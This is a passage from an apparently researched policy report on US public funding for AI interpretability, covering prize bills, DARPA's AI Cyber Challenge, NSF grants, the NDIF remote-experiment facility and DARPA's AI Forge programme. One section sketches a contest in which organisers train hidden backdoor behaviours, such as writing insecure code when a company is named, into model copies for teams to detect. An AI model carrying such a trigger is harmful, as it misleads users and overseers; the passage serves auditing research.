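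The U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) would require NSF to set up a prize programme within a year. Each challenge would fall into one or more of 16 categories, the last of which covers "cross-cutting challenges" such as robustness, interpretability, explainability and privacy. The bill requires a competition only on cancer, with at least $10 million for each winner, so NSF could choose other subjects, such as farming and space research, for the remaining prizes and never offer one for interpretability.

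Every other winner would receive at least $1 million. A large prize attracts attention and helps cover the cost of serious work, but the minimum would prevent NSF from paying $50,000 each to 20 teams for useful partial results. That could hurt interpretability research, where progress often comes from explaining one small mechanism at a time.

The bill authorises no specific sum. NSF could ask other agencies, companies, charities and state or local governments to contribute. The bill would bar NSF from considering those contributions when choosing winners, but not when choosing the challenges. An AI company could therefore offer to fund a prize for a problem it already expected to solve, or one that avoided awkward questions about its own models. NSF could refuse, though this would be harder if it had no other money for the programme.

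*Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), the sponsors' summary from Senator Cory Booker's office, calls prizes "proven tools" for spurring innovation. FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes for using AI* reported that the sponsors also pointed to hundreds of federal competitions over the past 15 years and described the approach as "cost-effective". The number of competitions shows that agencies know how to run them, but not that they cost less than grants for the same results. The audit study in the Future of AI Innovation Act would be a better way to find out.

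### Known answers in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA has already run a large AI prize competition with an objective test, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew what the systems should find.

They could also check each answer by running the software. A system proved that it had found a flaw by submitting an input that triggered it. It got credit for a repair by submitting a changed version of the program that no longer failed on that input and still worked normally. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them.

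They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, so the skills they had developed for the contest carried over to ordinary software. The organisers could confirm these finds without an answer key, because an input that makes a program fail proves that the flaw exists. Explanations of neural networks rarely come with such proof. If a team reports that a model refuses some requests because of a particular group of features, judges can test the claim by intervening on those features, but the result depends on which prompts they choose, and the test may miss a backup mechanism elsewhere in the network. Planted answers would therefore matter more in an interpretability contest than they did in DARPA's.

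DARPA also paid seven small businesses $1 million each to take part. The seven semi-finalists that qualified for the final won $2 million each, and the top three finalists shared another $8.5 million, for a total of $29.5 million. That is nearly three times what S. 3336 would authorise for two subjects over five years.

### A contest that judges could score

An interpretability contest could borrow DARPA's method by hiding a behaviour in a model and asking teams to find it, as researchers have already done in smaller experiments. One version would work like this:

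1. The organisers make 40 copies of a language model whose weights are public. They train a hidden behaviour into 30 of them, such as writing insecure code whenever the user mentions a certain company. They give the other ten a similar amount of harmless extra training, so that teams can't find the altered copies just by checking which weights have changed.
2. Each team receives the weights of all 40 copies, a week to work and the same amount of computing time. The agency pays for the computing, which lets universities compete with companies.
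3. For each copy, the team reports whether it contains a hidden behaviour, what triggers it and what the model then does.
4. The team also identifies the part of the network responsible. The judges disable that part and check that the behaviour stops while the model's other abilities survive. They then activate it without the trigger and check that the behaviour appears.

Step 4 makes this a contest in interpretability. A team could complete step 3 by trying millions of prompts until the model did something odd. That would be useful security testing but would reveal little about how the model works.

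The scoring would have to penalise false alarms. Suppose one team reports a hidden behaviour in all 40 copies and is correct for 30 of them, while a second team reports it in only 25 and is correct for 24. At one point per correct report, the first team wins by 30 to 24. Deducting three points for each false alarm would give the first team 30 − 30 = 0 and the second 24 − 3 = 21. The organisers would have to publish the penalty in advance, since it affects how cautious the teams should be.

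Behaviours that organisers plant in this contest through brief extra training may be easier to find than those that arise during a model's main training, and teams might learn to detect the planting method instead of understanding models. The organisers could reduce this problem by using several planting methods and keeping one secret until the final. But they could only plant behaviours they had thought of, and the most worrying behaviours may be ones that nobody expects.

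The results would also be easy to overstate. The careful team missed six of the 30 planted behaviours, or 20%. If its tool then found nothing wrong in a commercial model, nobody could infer a 20% chance of a hidden problem, because the number of natural behaviours and the rate at which the tool misses them are both unknown. A developer could still be tempted to advertise the clean result.

The contest also would not reward explanations of normal behaviour, such as why a model refuses a loan or recommends an antibiotic. It would not test whether a borrower or doctor could use the explanation, so it would measure something closer to interpretability than to explainability. Testing usefulness would mean having people make decisions with and without the explanations, as DARPA's Explainable AI teams did, which would add months and considerable expense.

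S. 3336 would allow DHS to hold this contest, because its list of judging considerations doesn't rule out an objective score. But DHS would also have to consider "broadly applicable principles," and a team might win with tricks that work only on hidden triggers. A team that could explain how networks store information might find no triggers within a week. DHS could have an expert panel judge such work in a separate phase, but it would then again be rewarding whichever explanation the panel found most convincing.

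## National Science Foundation grants and shared facilities

NSF has given grants for research on explaining AI, although no law is dedicated to the subject. Congress provides a large sum for research in general, and NSF officials decide which topics to invite proposals on. Reviewers judge the proposals on scientific merit and wider benefits, and NSF funds about 18% of those that compete for awards.

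Programmes open to many topics in computer science fund some of this research. In 2020 researchers at the University of California, Irvine and Harvard won $450,000 over three years to study how attackers could manipulate explanation software, according to UC Irvine's *Professor Sameer Singh Receives NSF Grant to Explore and Address Vulnerabilities* (2020). For example, a dishonest lender could try to make its explanation tool hide the model's use of postcodes. Wake Forest University has $175,000 to make explanation methods faster, under the award *Towards Efficient Interpretation for Explainable Learning*. Stanford has $270,000 for *Explainability and reproducibility in AI-powered science*, which is meant to help scientists check what an AI system has discovered.

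NSF has also run two larger programmes with private partners, and it funds a shared facility that lets academics examine the internal workings of very large models.

### Fairness in AI, with Amazon

NSF and Amazon invited proposals on fairness in AI from 2019 to 2021. In the 2019 call, NSF expected to spend $7.6 million on six to nine projects. The 2021 call had the same expected budget but offered 10 to 12 awards of $600,000 to $1 million each. Amazon paid part of the cost but had no say in choosing the winners.

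Explainability was one topic on a list that also included bias, accountability and ethical decision-making. NSF's reasoning was that people who understand how a model reaches its outputs can find out what makes it unfair. Three projects put explanation at the centre:

- The University of Chicago, Harvard and Irvine shared a project on explanations that adapt to the reader and respond to questions. NSF's record of Chicago's part shows $375,000 from February 2021 to January 2024.
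- Duke University received $625,000 for methods to guide the care of critically ill patients at risk of seizures, Healthcare IT News' *NSF and Amazon award $1M for healthcare AI integrity* reported. The team planned to use short decision trees, which a doctor can read from top to bottom, instead of adding explanations to an opaque model.
- Bowling Green State University won an award to make the risk scores used in juvenile justice more transparent.

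The Chicago team also planned to improve two automatic tests of explanations, called comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Suppose an explanation lists debts and credit history as the reasons for a refusal. The comprehensiveness test removes those two inputs and measures how much the model's output changes. The sufficiency test keeps only those two and measures how close the output stays to the original. Passing both is some evidence of faithfulness. But as with other methods that delete inputs, a large change may only mean that the altered data is unlike the data the model was trained on.

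Most of the programme's money went to subjects other than explanation, such as speech recognition, auctions and graduate admissions. Judging by titles and summaries, only one of the 11 projects NSF announced in 2021 and two of the 13 it announced in 2022 were mainly about explanation.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with private philanthropy

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for research on AI systems that developers can show, with high confidence, to be safe. The call offered $20 million over fiscal years 2023 and 2024, in awards of up to $1.5 million. NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI, and the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for NSF to pass on to the research teams.

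The call came close to describing mechanistic interpretability. NSF noted that making some systems safe may require new ways to reverse-engineer a trained model and read its internal logic, to catch behaviour that external testing would miss. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a forum post announcing the call, said that work on transparency was in scope.

None of the summaries of the 11 projects in the first round, worth $10.9 million, mentions interpretability. NSF funded work on self-driving cars, power grids, robots and methods for detecting unfamiliar data. The projects closest to interpretability were one at Harvard on mathematical guarantees for generative AI and one at UCLA and the University of Illinois on checking the safety of generated sequences, such as text.

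This may be because every proposal had to define safety precisely for a whole system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and include a way to verify it. An engineer designing a power grid controller can do that, but a researcher studying how a language model stores facts usually can't, because nobody knows yet what safety property would follow from the answer. Mentioning interpretability as one possibility did not oblige anyone to fund it, and the same was true of the wording that Foushee added to H.R. 9363. NSF has since archived the programme.

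### Why academics study small models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is NSF's most direct investment in mechanistic interpretability. "Inference" here means running a trained model, and the "fabric" is a set of shared computers and software. NSF granted Northeastern University $9 million for the project, which the computer scientist David Bau leads. The university announced the grant on May 2, 2024, in *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*.

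HigherGov's copy of the federal award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, lists a term of May 2024 to April 2028. NSF had legally committed $1.6 million at the start and $6.2 million by August 2025. The $9 million is the amount NSF announced for the whole project, and Northeastern may have spent less than the $6.2 million committed by then.

Academics face two obstacles when they try to study the largest models. Some companies keep the weights of their best models secret, and customers of their chatbots see only the output text, not the internal activations. Other developers publish their weights, but a very large model is expensive to run. At the usual precision of two bytes per weight, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, needs about 810 gigabytes of memory just to hold them. A high-end graphics processor (GPU) of the kind many laboratories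 use has 80 gigabytes, so a laboratory would need at least 11 of them, plus software to split the model across them and collect activations from the right GPU.

To measure how far academic research had fallen behind model development, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, recorded the largest open model in each of 184 interpretability papers. In 2019 and 2020, the median model that developers released was 2.7 times as large as the median model that researchers studied. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

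This gap doesn't prove that researchers lacked computers, since some would choose a small model anyway because it is easier to analyse completely. The survey also left out papers that studied only closed models, so it provides little evidence of what companies learn from their own models. Still, a mechanism found in a weak model may not exist in a strong one, and researchers can't check without access to the strong one.

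### How a remote experiment works

NDIF keeps large models running on GPUs at the University of Illinois and lets researchers send their experiments to them. The software that makes this possible, NNsight, extends PyTorch, the programming library that many AI researchers already use. An experiment goes through five steps:

1. The researcher loads an empty outline of the model on a laptop. It contains the names and sizes of the layers but no weights.
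2. The researcher writes ordinary code that says what to read or change at which layer. NNsight doesn't run this code yet. It records the operations in an "intervention graph", a list of calculations with arrows showing where each one takes numbers from the model and where it puts numbers back.
3. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF.
4. NDIF passes the graph to the GPUs that hold the model. They run the model on the researcher's prompt and carry out the extra operations at the chosen layers.
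5. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving, such as one layer's activations or the final scores.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show the method with a version of activation patching. They give a small Llama model two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". At the sixth layer, they replace the activations for the last part of "Louvre" with those for the last part of "Colosseum". The model then completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome" instead of "Paris". The experiment takes 19 lines of code, and adding `remote=True` to one of them runs it on NDIF instead of the researcher's own machine.

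Sending the experiment to the model saves a great deal of traffic. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which produces 16,000 numbers for every word, at two bytes per number. The activations for a 1,000-word prompt then take up

100 × 16,000 × 2 × 1,000 = 3.2 billion bytes

or 3.2 gigabytes. Over a connection that carries 60 megabytes a second, downloading them would take almost a minute. If the researcher only wants to know how far Paris leads Rome, NDIF can calculate the difference on its own machines and return a single number. Petals, an earlier system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, has to send activations to the researcher for editing and then take them back. In the developers' tests, the two systems were about equally fast at running a model normally, but NDIF was much faster at patching.

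NDIF was also compared with a dedicated machine on models of up to 66 billion weights. Larger models took longer to load on the dedicated machine, while NDIF already had its models loaded. Communication with NDIF added a roughly constant delay to each experiment, and NDIF was faster overall for models of 3 billion weights or more.

The graph also lets many people share one model safely. Anthropic's internal tool, Garçon, lets researchers run any code on a large model, so each researcher needs a separate copy. NDIF accepts only recorded operations and applies them temporarily, so one user's changes don't affect the next user's results.

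### What NDIF offers and who has used it

Access is free for researchers and educational users with a U.S. affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Anyone can download NNsight and run it on their own hardware. The team also offers a website for running experiments without writing code. The award pays for training with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

NDIF opened Llama 3.1 405B to a group of test users around the end of 2024. It has since hosted other sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B and an image generator. These language models came out between 2021 and 2025, so they are well behind the best models of late 2026.

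NDIF's hardware limits which models it can keep loaded. A copy of its home page from June 2026, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four smaller GPUs each. The eight H200s have about 1,100 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for Llama 3.1 405B but not for a second model of that size. The page marks two smaller Llama models as "hot" and the two largest models as "warm", which probably means NDIF loads the large ones only when someone requests them. If so, the first user has to wait for the model to load, and the speed tests did not include that delay.

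Researchers have used NDIF to study how language models represent concepts across languages, process sentences, and reason about what other people believe, according to the team's 2026 conference abstract, *NDIF*. More than 110 published papers have used NDIF or NNsight, according to the June copy of the home page. That count doesn't measure how much the public hardware contributed, because some researchers may have run NNsight on their own machines. European researchers have set up or proposed a counterpart, described in *eDIF* (2025), which suggests that others find the design useful.

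NDIF cannot host closed models such as Claude or ChatGPT unless Anthropic or OpenAI agrees. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt the same system, since researchers can probe a model through NNsight without having its weights. This arrangement could also help NIST's laboratories, which would need access to activations to test explanations of closed models. A company might still refuse, because activations can reveal trade secrets and detailed access can help people get around a model's safeguards.

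### The National AI Research Resource and two bills

The National AI Research Resource, which is broader than NDIF, gives researchers computing time, data and models from government agencies and companies for AI research of all kinds. An interpretability laboratory could use it to get GPUs but would have to set up the model itself. NSF runs the resource as a pilot, which started under an executive order by President Biden and continued after President Trump revoked the order. By spring 2025 it had supported more than 340 projects, with contributions from 14 agencies and 26 outside partners, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

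The CREATE AI Act, H.R. 2385, would put a full-scale version of the AI research resource into law. Representative Jay Obernolte reintroduced the bill in 2025, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to codify AI research resource at NSF gets reboot* (2025) reported. In the previous Congress, it passed committees in both chambers but never reached a floor vote. NSF still listed the resource as a pilot in autumn 2026, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. The bill would guarantee a place to run experiments but would not guarantee any money for interpretability research.

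H.R. 6402 would require the National Academy of Sciences to set up grants for developing safe AI models and for safety research, according to the American Institute of Physics bill tracker, *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2025). The Academy is a private, non-profit organisation best known for advising the government, so the programme would be outside NSF's existing grant system. The bill's stated purpose doesn't mention interpretability. Its sponsor introduced it on December 3, 2025. By February 2026 it had no co-sponsors and no further action, and it too will lapse in January.

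### Cancelled grants and the fight over NSF's budget

In spring 2025 NSF cancelled many grants that it said no longer fitted its priorities, including grants on diversity and on misinformation. The NDIF award was not cancelled, and HigherGov listed it as ongoing that August. Many Fairness in AI awards had already ended or were about to end, because they lasted three years at most. The program could otherwise have been an obvious target, since its calls encouraged proposals from institutions serving underrepresented groups.

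An executive order of August 2025 also requires senior political appointees to review discretionary grants across the government. This could help or hurt interpretability research, because this administration has supported the subject but appointees can change their priorities before a four-year grant ends. In April 2026 President Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policy and approves its largest awards. The seats were still empty in July.

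The larger threat is a proposed cut to NSF's budget. Congress gave NSF $9.06 billion for fiscal year 2025 and $8.75 billion for 2026, according to the House Science Committee. The President requested $3.96 billion for 2027, 55% less than in 2026. The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act authorises $18.9 billion for 2027 but does not provide the money. Congress has not finished the 2027 spending bills.

Under the request, NSF expects to fund 7% of competitive proposals instead of 18%. The agency already has to turn down good work. In 2021, its director testified that it was funding only half of what it could have funded.

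AI would lose much less than other fields. The request includes $655.2 million for AI, while NSF says on its website that it usually invests over $700 million a year. Interpretability researchers might therefore do better than the 7% average suggests. However, NSF could protect the AI total and still shift the money towards using AI in other sciences. Interpretability also depends on statistics, psychology and neuroscience, which could be cut even if AI funding is protected.

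### Why the total is hard to count

There is no official figure for federal spending on interpretability. NSF reports how much it spends on AI but does not separate out research on explaining it, so anyone who wants a total has to search the award records. The records have several traps:

- Project records cover different shares of the money. NSF's database leaves out Amazon's contribution to Fairness in AI awards, while the $20 million announced for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems appears to include Open Philanthropy's $5 million.
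- Universities that work together may have separate awards. Chicago's $375,000 covers only its own part of a three-university project.
- Sources give different sums for the same award. A Tulane University project on interpretable AI appears at $597,729 in one copy of NSF's data and at $418,410 in another. One figure may be the planned total and the other the amount committed so far.
- Search terms miss relevant projects and find irrelevant ones. An abstract may mention interpretability as a side benefit, or describe "reverse-engineering" a model without using the word.
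- Because of the September 2026 order on terminology, NSF's *Super Intelligence* page now uses that term for AI, so a search may need both.

The definition makes an even bigger difference. A narrow count might include the $6.2 million committed to NDIF and the six smaller awards with known sums at Duke, Chicago, Irvine and Harvard, Tulane, Stanford and Wake Forest. Using the lower figure for Tulane, these total about $8.5 million over several years. A broad count might include every programme that listed the subject: $7.6 million for the 2019 Fairness in AI call, $9.5 million for the 2022 awards, $20 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and $9 million for NDIF. Excluding the 2021 Fairness in AI awards, that comes to $46.1 million, more than five times the narrow count.

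Neither sum is an estimate of government spending, because the narrow count misses any award the search didn't find and the broad one includes private money and research on power grids. For a proper estimate, someone would have to read the abstracts, decide what share of each project concerns interpretability, and publish those decisions so that others could check them. The estimate would also have to cover DARPA's contracts and avoid double-counting joint programmes such as AI Forge, in which NSF is a partner.

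## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the AI Forge programme

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of recommendations to federal agencies. The plan says that the inner workings of frontier systems, the most capable AI models, are poorly understood and that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It presents this mainly as an obstacle to using AI, because it is hard to rely on an unpredictable system in defence or in other work where lives are at stake.

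The 2025 AI Action Plan recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, led by DARPA in collaboration with CAISI and NSF. DARPA and NSF announced the resulting programme, AI Forge, in June 2026. DARPA's guide for research teams that want to join, also titled *AI Forge*, reproduces the recommendation.

### Authority and money

The plan sets out the president's priorities, but it is not a law and provides no money. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing for a hearing that January, describes the plan's contents as recommendations and asks what legislation should complement them.

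DARPA and NSF cited the AI Action Plan when they announced AI Forge, but they did not name a statute or a budget line. They are probably relying on their general research authority and funds, which makes the programme's budget hard to trace.

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, has published one figure for the programme, in a press release that lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" among its joint interests with NSF (reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*). The department didn't say which agency would pay, over which years, or whether Congress had already appropriated the money, though it did give a starting year, 2028, for another item on the list, a $200 million network of automated laboratories. The $40 million therefore can't be counted as appropriated or spent. Before the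 cost of running the programme, it would pay for 26 projects across all the research areas at $1.5 million each, the maximum in the first funding cycle.

AI Forge does not depend on a pending bill, so it won't lapse when the 119th Congress ends in January. But DARPA could end it without asking Congress. Senator Schatz's 2025 amendment would have required DARPA to report to Congress on its interpretability research, whereas a White House recommendation does not.

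### From a workshop to a call for universities

DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. They agreed on the problems the programme should address. DARPA's account mentions no university researchers, although universities are supposed to solve the problems. The problems therefore came from organisations that make AI systems or expect to use them. These organisations know where current systems fail, but the companies also had a chance to steer the programme away from problems that might embarrass them.

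On June 1, 2026, DARPA published the resulting list of 15 challenges, five for each subject. The agency argued that private companies neglect many national security problems because solving them brings no quick profit. In the accompanying announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), programme manager Matthew Marge said he expected the partners to complement each other, since companies have the largest models and the computers to run them, while universities do basic research and train new researchers. He said some risky projects are difficult for either to pursue alone.

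DARPA also asked universities that day to describe their capabilities. The request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), was not yet a call for proposals. It described projects lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards each year. Each university could send one response of up to eight pages. DARPA asked, among other things, whether the university could do classified work and whether it had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days.

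DARPA received nearly 130 responses, which suggests that it will have enough applicants to choose from. It presented the responses as proof of urgent national demand for the programme, but they are weak evidence of that, because an eight-page response takes a university little effort and could lead to funding.

### The five interpretability challenges

DARPA defines AI interpretability as the science of making the "behavior, decisions, and impacts" of AI systems understandable to humans. This definition also covers explainability, and it includes research that doesn't look inside a model. DARPA aims for "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that help people anticipate failures and make decisions during a mission.

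**Causal diagnosis** is the one clearly mechanistic challenge. DARPA notes that many current methods provide only correlations. It wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision, how they will behave under stress and how they change while the system is running. Activation patching already tests for causes, but usually on a narrow set of prompts chosen by the researcher, whereas DARPA wants tools that let operators predict behaviour in the field.

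Suppose researchers study a model that finds ships in satellite images and trace its decisions to a component that detects wakes. They could predict that the model will miss ships at anchor, which leave no wake, and test it on 200 images of anchored ships and 200 of moving ones. If the model misses 150 of the anchored ships and only 10 of the moving ones, the prediction has held and operators know when to distrust the model. The researchers would still need to disable the component and check that the model starts missing moving ships too, because the misses might have another cause, such as the harbours where ships tend to anchor.

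DARPA mentions a second use for such tools. Researchers could examine models trained on scientific data to find concepts that scientists don't yet have.

**Black-box analysis of long failures.** Some AI systems fail only after a long series of steps, and the cause may be a small error near the beginning. DARPA wants tools that find such causes "without access to model internals", so this challenge does not involve mechanistic interpretability. It also wants the tools to monitor systems continuously and keep records that investigators can verify, so that someone can be held accountable.

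One possible way to investigate an AI system's failure is to replay the events with a single change. Suppose a system that orders spare parts for an air base buys 1,000 engines instead of 10, after 400 recorded steps. An investigator suspects step 30, where the system misread a table. The investigator restarts the system just before that step, corrects the reading and lets it continue. One replay is weak evidence because these systems act partly at random. But if the wrong order appears in 45 of 50 replays with the original reading and in only 5 of 50 with the corrected one, the misreading very probably contributed to the failure.

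Testing every step this way would take 40,000 replays (400 × 100), so researchers would need a way to pick out suspicious steps with less computation. They would also need a good simulation of everything outside the system, because the suppliers who answered its emails can't repeat the exchange for each replay. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve this problem, because customers lose money when an AI system fails late in a long task. DARPA's argument that industry neglects such work is therefore weaker here than for purely military problems.

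Experts currently have to analyse models case by case, which takes too long when there are many models and uses. DARPA wants software that automatically explains a model's behaviour, adapts the explanation to the user's job, and works with text, images, sound and other sensor data. It warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that make users trust a system too much, so it also wants continuous checks on the explanations.

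Work on this challenge could be mechanistic or not. One team might use a language model to name the features in a sparse autoencoder. The team could test each name by predicting which new inputs will activate the feature, then switch the feature off to see what changes. Another team might have a chatbot summarise a system's activity log for a commander, without examining the model. In both projects, a neural network that nobody fully understands writes the explanation. A second chatbot would therefore be a poor check, since both could accept the same false explanation.

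An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by making plans, using software tools and storing notes. DARPA wants operators to be able to trace how an agent formed its goals, why it chose a tool and how its memory changed. When a monitor detects odd behaviour, the new methods should suggest causes that researchers can test.

This challenge is partly mechanistic. DARPA's suggestions include reconstructing an agent's internal state, which would probably require its activations, and tracing strange behaviour to a specific part of its training. They also include behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures, which researchers could collect by watching what agents do. An agent's written plan would help an operator, though it might not reflect the agent's actual reasoning.

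**Evaluation of AI used for science.** The last challenge is to find ways for people to check an AI system's scientific results when the system has more knowledge than human experts. This challenge is not mechanistic and has little to do with interpretability. Some results are easy to check, such as a formal proof, which software can verify even if nobody knows how the model found it. A proposed explanation of a disease is harder to check, because the decisive experiment may take years and experts may disagree about the evidence in the meantime.

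DARPA wants each result to come with a package of traceable evidence that combines human and AI judgements. It also wants the AI judges to be tested. This would help other scientists decide which results they can build on, but they could learn that a result is correct and still not know how the model reached it.

A university could thus win an "interpretability" award for a project that never looks inside a model.

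AI Forge's other two original research areas are adversarial robustness and AI control, which covers ways to keep systems within their operators' intentions.

### How a university wins an award

A non-profit organisation, Riverside Research, runs the forum through which universities apply, and the company GovSignals operates its website. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets out the procedure:

1. A university joins the forum, and Riverside Research sends members the call for proposals.
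2. The university submits one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge, with a letter of endorsement from its administration.
3. A Governing Council reviews the abstracts and invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day, where they present their projects.
4. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each of them.
5. The teams work for 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the council.

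Each university may submit only one abstract across all the challenges. A university with strong groups in interpretability and computer security must choose between them before the council sees either idea, though its researchers can still join any number of teams led by other universities. The limit also keeps the number of abstracts manageable. If 129 universities each sent one, the council would get an average of fewer than nine for each of the 15 challenges.

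The first cycle capped each project's budget at $1.5 million, half the top figure DARPA mentioned in June. The cap included overhead, which universities charge for buildings and administration. If overhead adds 50% to direct costs, $1 million remains for salaries, tuition and travel. One lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their working time on the project. The maximum annual funding per project is similar to what DARPA planned for each team in its earlier Explainable AI programme, but those teams had four years.

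Computing is separate from this budget. Applicants estimate how much cloud computing or how many model credits they need, with no fixed limit per project. This support could be worth more than the cash to a university laboratory, but its value for interpretability depends on the kind of access. Model credits normally pay for use of the developer's ordinary interface, which returns text but not activations. A team with these credits could investigate long failures but couldn't patch activations. To do that, it would have to use an open model on rented processors, or persuade a company to run the experiments on the company's own machines, as NDIF's developers have proposed.

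GovSignals does not specify which kind of access applicants should expect. Its list of participants includes government sponsors and universities but no AI companies, although DARPA designed the programme around their models. One partner, NIST's centre CAISSI (formerly CAISI), could negotiate access. NIST describes it as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

The teams should publish their results under permissive open-source licences, which let anyone use and change the code. Riverside Research encourages the Apache 2.0 licence and accepts similar ones if the government approves. In June, DARPA had asked only that participants share results with each other, "preferably" under open licences. The stricter wording is good for interpretability research because outsiders can test a published tool on other models.

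### The first cycle and after

In late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. GovSignals' *AI Forge* has since described the first cycle as closed. Neither DARPA's programme page nor the forum's public pages name a winning team, though Riverside Research could have signed subcontracts without announcing them on those pages. As of early December 2026, the public record contains a $40 million figure and a finished application round, but no named award or amount spent.

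The forum has posted challenges for a second cycle, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, and promised a schedule for October 23. The second cycle has nine challenges, down from 15. Two are on interpretability, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability", down from five. Evaluating AI for science has moved to a new fourth area, AI Assurance, where it fits better. Automated explanation and agents no longer have their own interpretability challenges, although teams could still study agents under the remaining two.

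Interpretability's share of the challenges has thus fallen from one third to two ninths. Its share of the money may differ, because DARPA hasn't said it will divide the awards evenly.

### Twelve months, and new challenges every six

DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months because the technology changes quickly. That might be wise, given how soon the Explainable AI programme's software became outdated. A one-year project can start with a current model and finish while people are still using that model. If the project fails, the loss is limited to $1.5 million and some computing time.

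A year is short for a university. A team that needs four months to hire a researcher and two to write up its results has only six left for the research. The schedule therefore favours groups that already have staff and a promising method over groups with a new idea and no staff. The established groups may well produce a better version of a tool they were already building. The published procedure ends with the demonstration and includes no second year for projects that go well.

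Frequent revision also makes progress harder to measure. If DARPA kept one test of causal diagnosis for several years, it could see whether the tools of 2028 beat those of 2026. Teams working on changing challenges will probably use different tests, as the Explainable AI teams did. A losing team can resubmit an idea only if it fits the next list of challenges, so some proposals on automated explanation may be ineligible for resubmission.

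*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, an outside proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists in June 2025, recommended a research consortium with flexible funding and a fellowship to bring more technical experts into the field. AI Forge has the consortium, and its projects can pay students' stipends and tuition. However, a doctorate takes about five years, so a student would need other funding for most of it.

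### Foreign researchers and military aims

Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part, even as technical leads, but need approval before the pitch stage. Each foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification, a security form and two identity documents.

The government has reason to be careful because participants may get access to companies' best models and learn which military uses concern officials most. But the restrictions do little to protect the results, which the teams are supposed to publish under open licences. The restrictions could also deprive the programme of talent. Many doctoral students and junior researchers in American computer science are foreign, and a team in a hurry may leave them out to avoid the paperwork.

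AI Forge's aims are openly military. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, and all except NSF and CAISI belong to the armed forces, the Department of War or the intelligence agencies. One of them, the Pentagon's AI office, has since become the Super Intelligence Office, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. NSF mainly supports civilian science, and its assistant director Erwin Gianchandani said the programme would benefit national security and "ultimately, all Americans".

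Civilian benefits are plausible for the causal challenge. A method that finds the mechanism behind a model's failure to detect a ship might also find the one behind a refused loan. Tools for investigating failures in long tasks could be useful to any company that runs AI agents. Civilian benefits are less likely where explanations have to suit a particular user, because one designed for a drone operator may not help a borrower or a doctor. Some researchers will also refuse to work on military systems, so the programme will lose some potential contributors.

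### What would count as success

DARPA wrote that it will judge AI Forge by its new techniques and by whether it creates a lasting partnership with "shared tools, common standards, and credible, verifiable benchmarks". It set no targets, dates or baseline. For interpretability, it asked for rigorous tests relevant to military missions but did not provide any. The Explainable AI programme had a more specific evaluation plan.

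The demonstration at the end of each project won't fill this gap if the team chooses what to demonstrate. In the ship example, researchers could pick the images on which their prediction works best. The Governing Council could prevent this by keeping a set of images secret until the final day, which would be cheap and fit into a 12-month project.

DARPA also has a broader hypothesis that early research shared among competitors can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. NSF's *AI Forge* presents the same idea as a founding principle of the programme. Adoption would be a misleading measure of interpretability research, because agencies may adopt AI to save money or because their superiors order them to, whether or not anyone can explain it. A good diagnostic tool might even reduce adoption, by showing that a system finds ships by their wakes and so should not be used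 in harbours.

The goal of common standards depends partly on CAISSI, the partner with the closest links to NIST's standards work. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the centre in November as having no permanent leader and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. Unless that changes, NIST's laboratories or the universities may have to turn the projects' methods into tests that others can use.

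## What public support is meant to achieve, and the case for and against it

DARPA wants AI Forge to help the military rely on AI, while Congress wrote the credit rules to help people who are refused credit. A tool that serves one purpose may be useless for the other. Supporters of public funding cite five aims in all. Research is only the first step towards each, and the later steps can fail even if the research succeeds.

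### Letting people contest decisions

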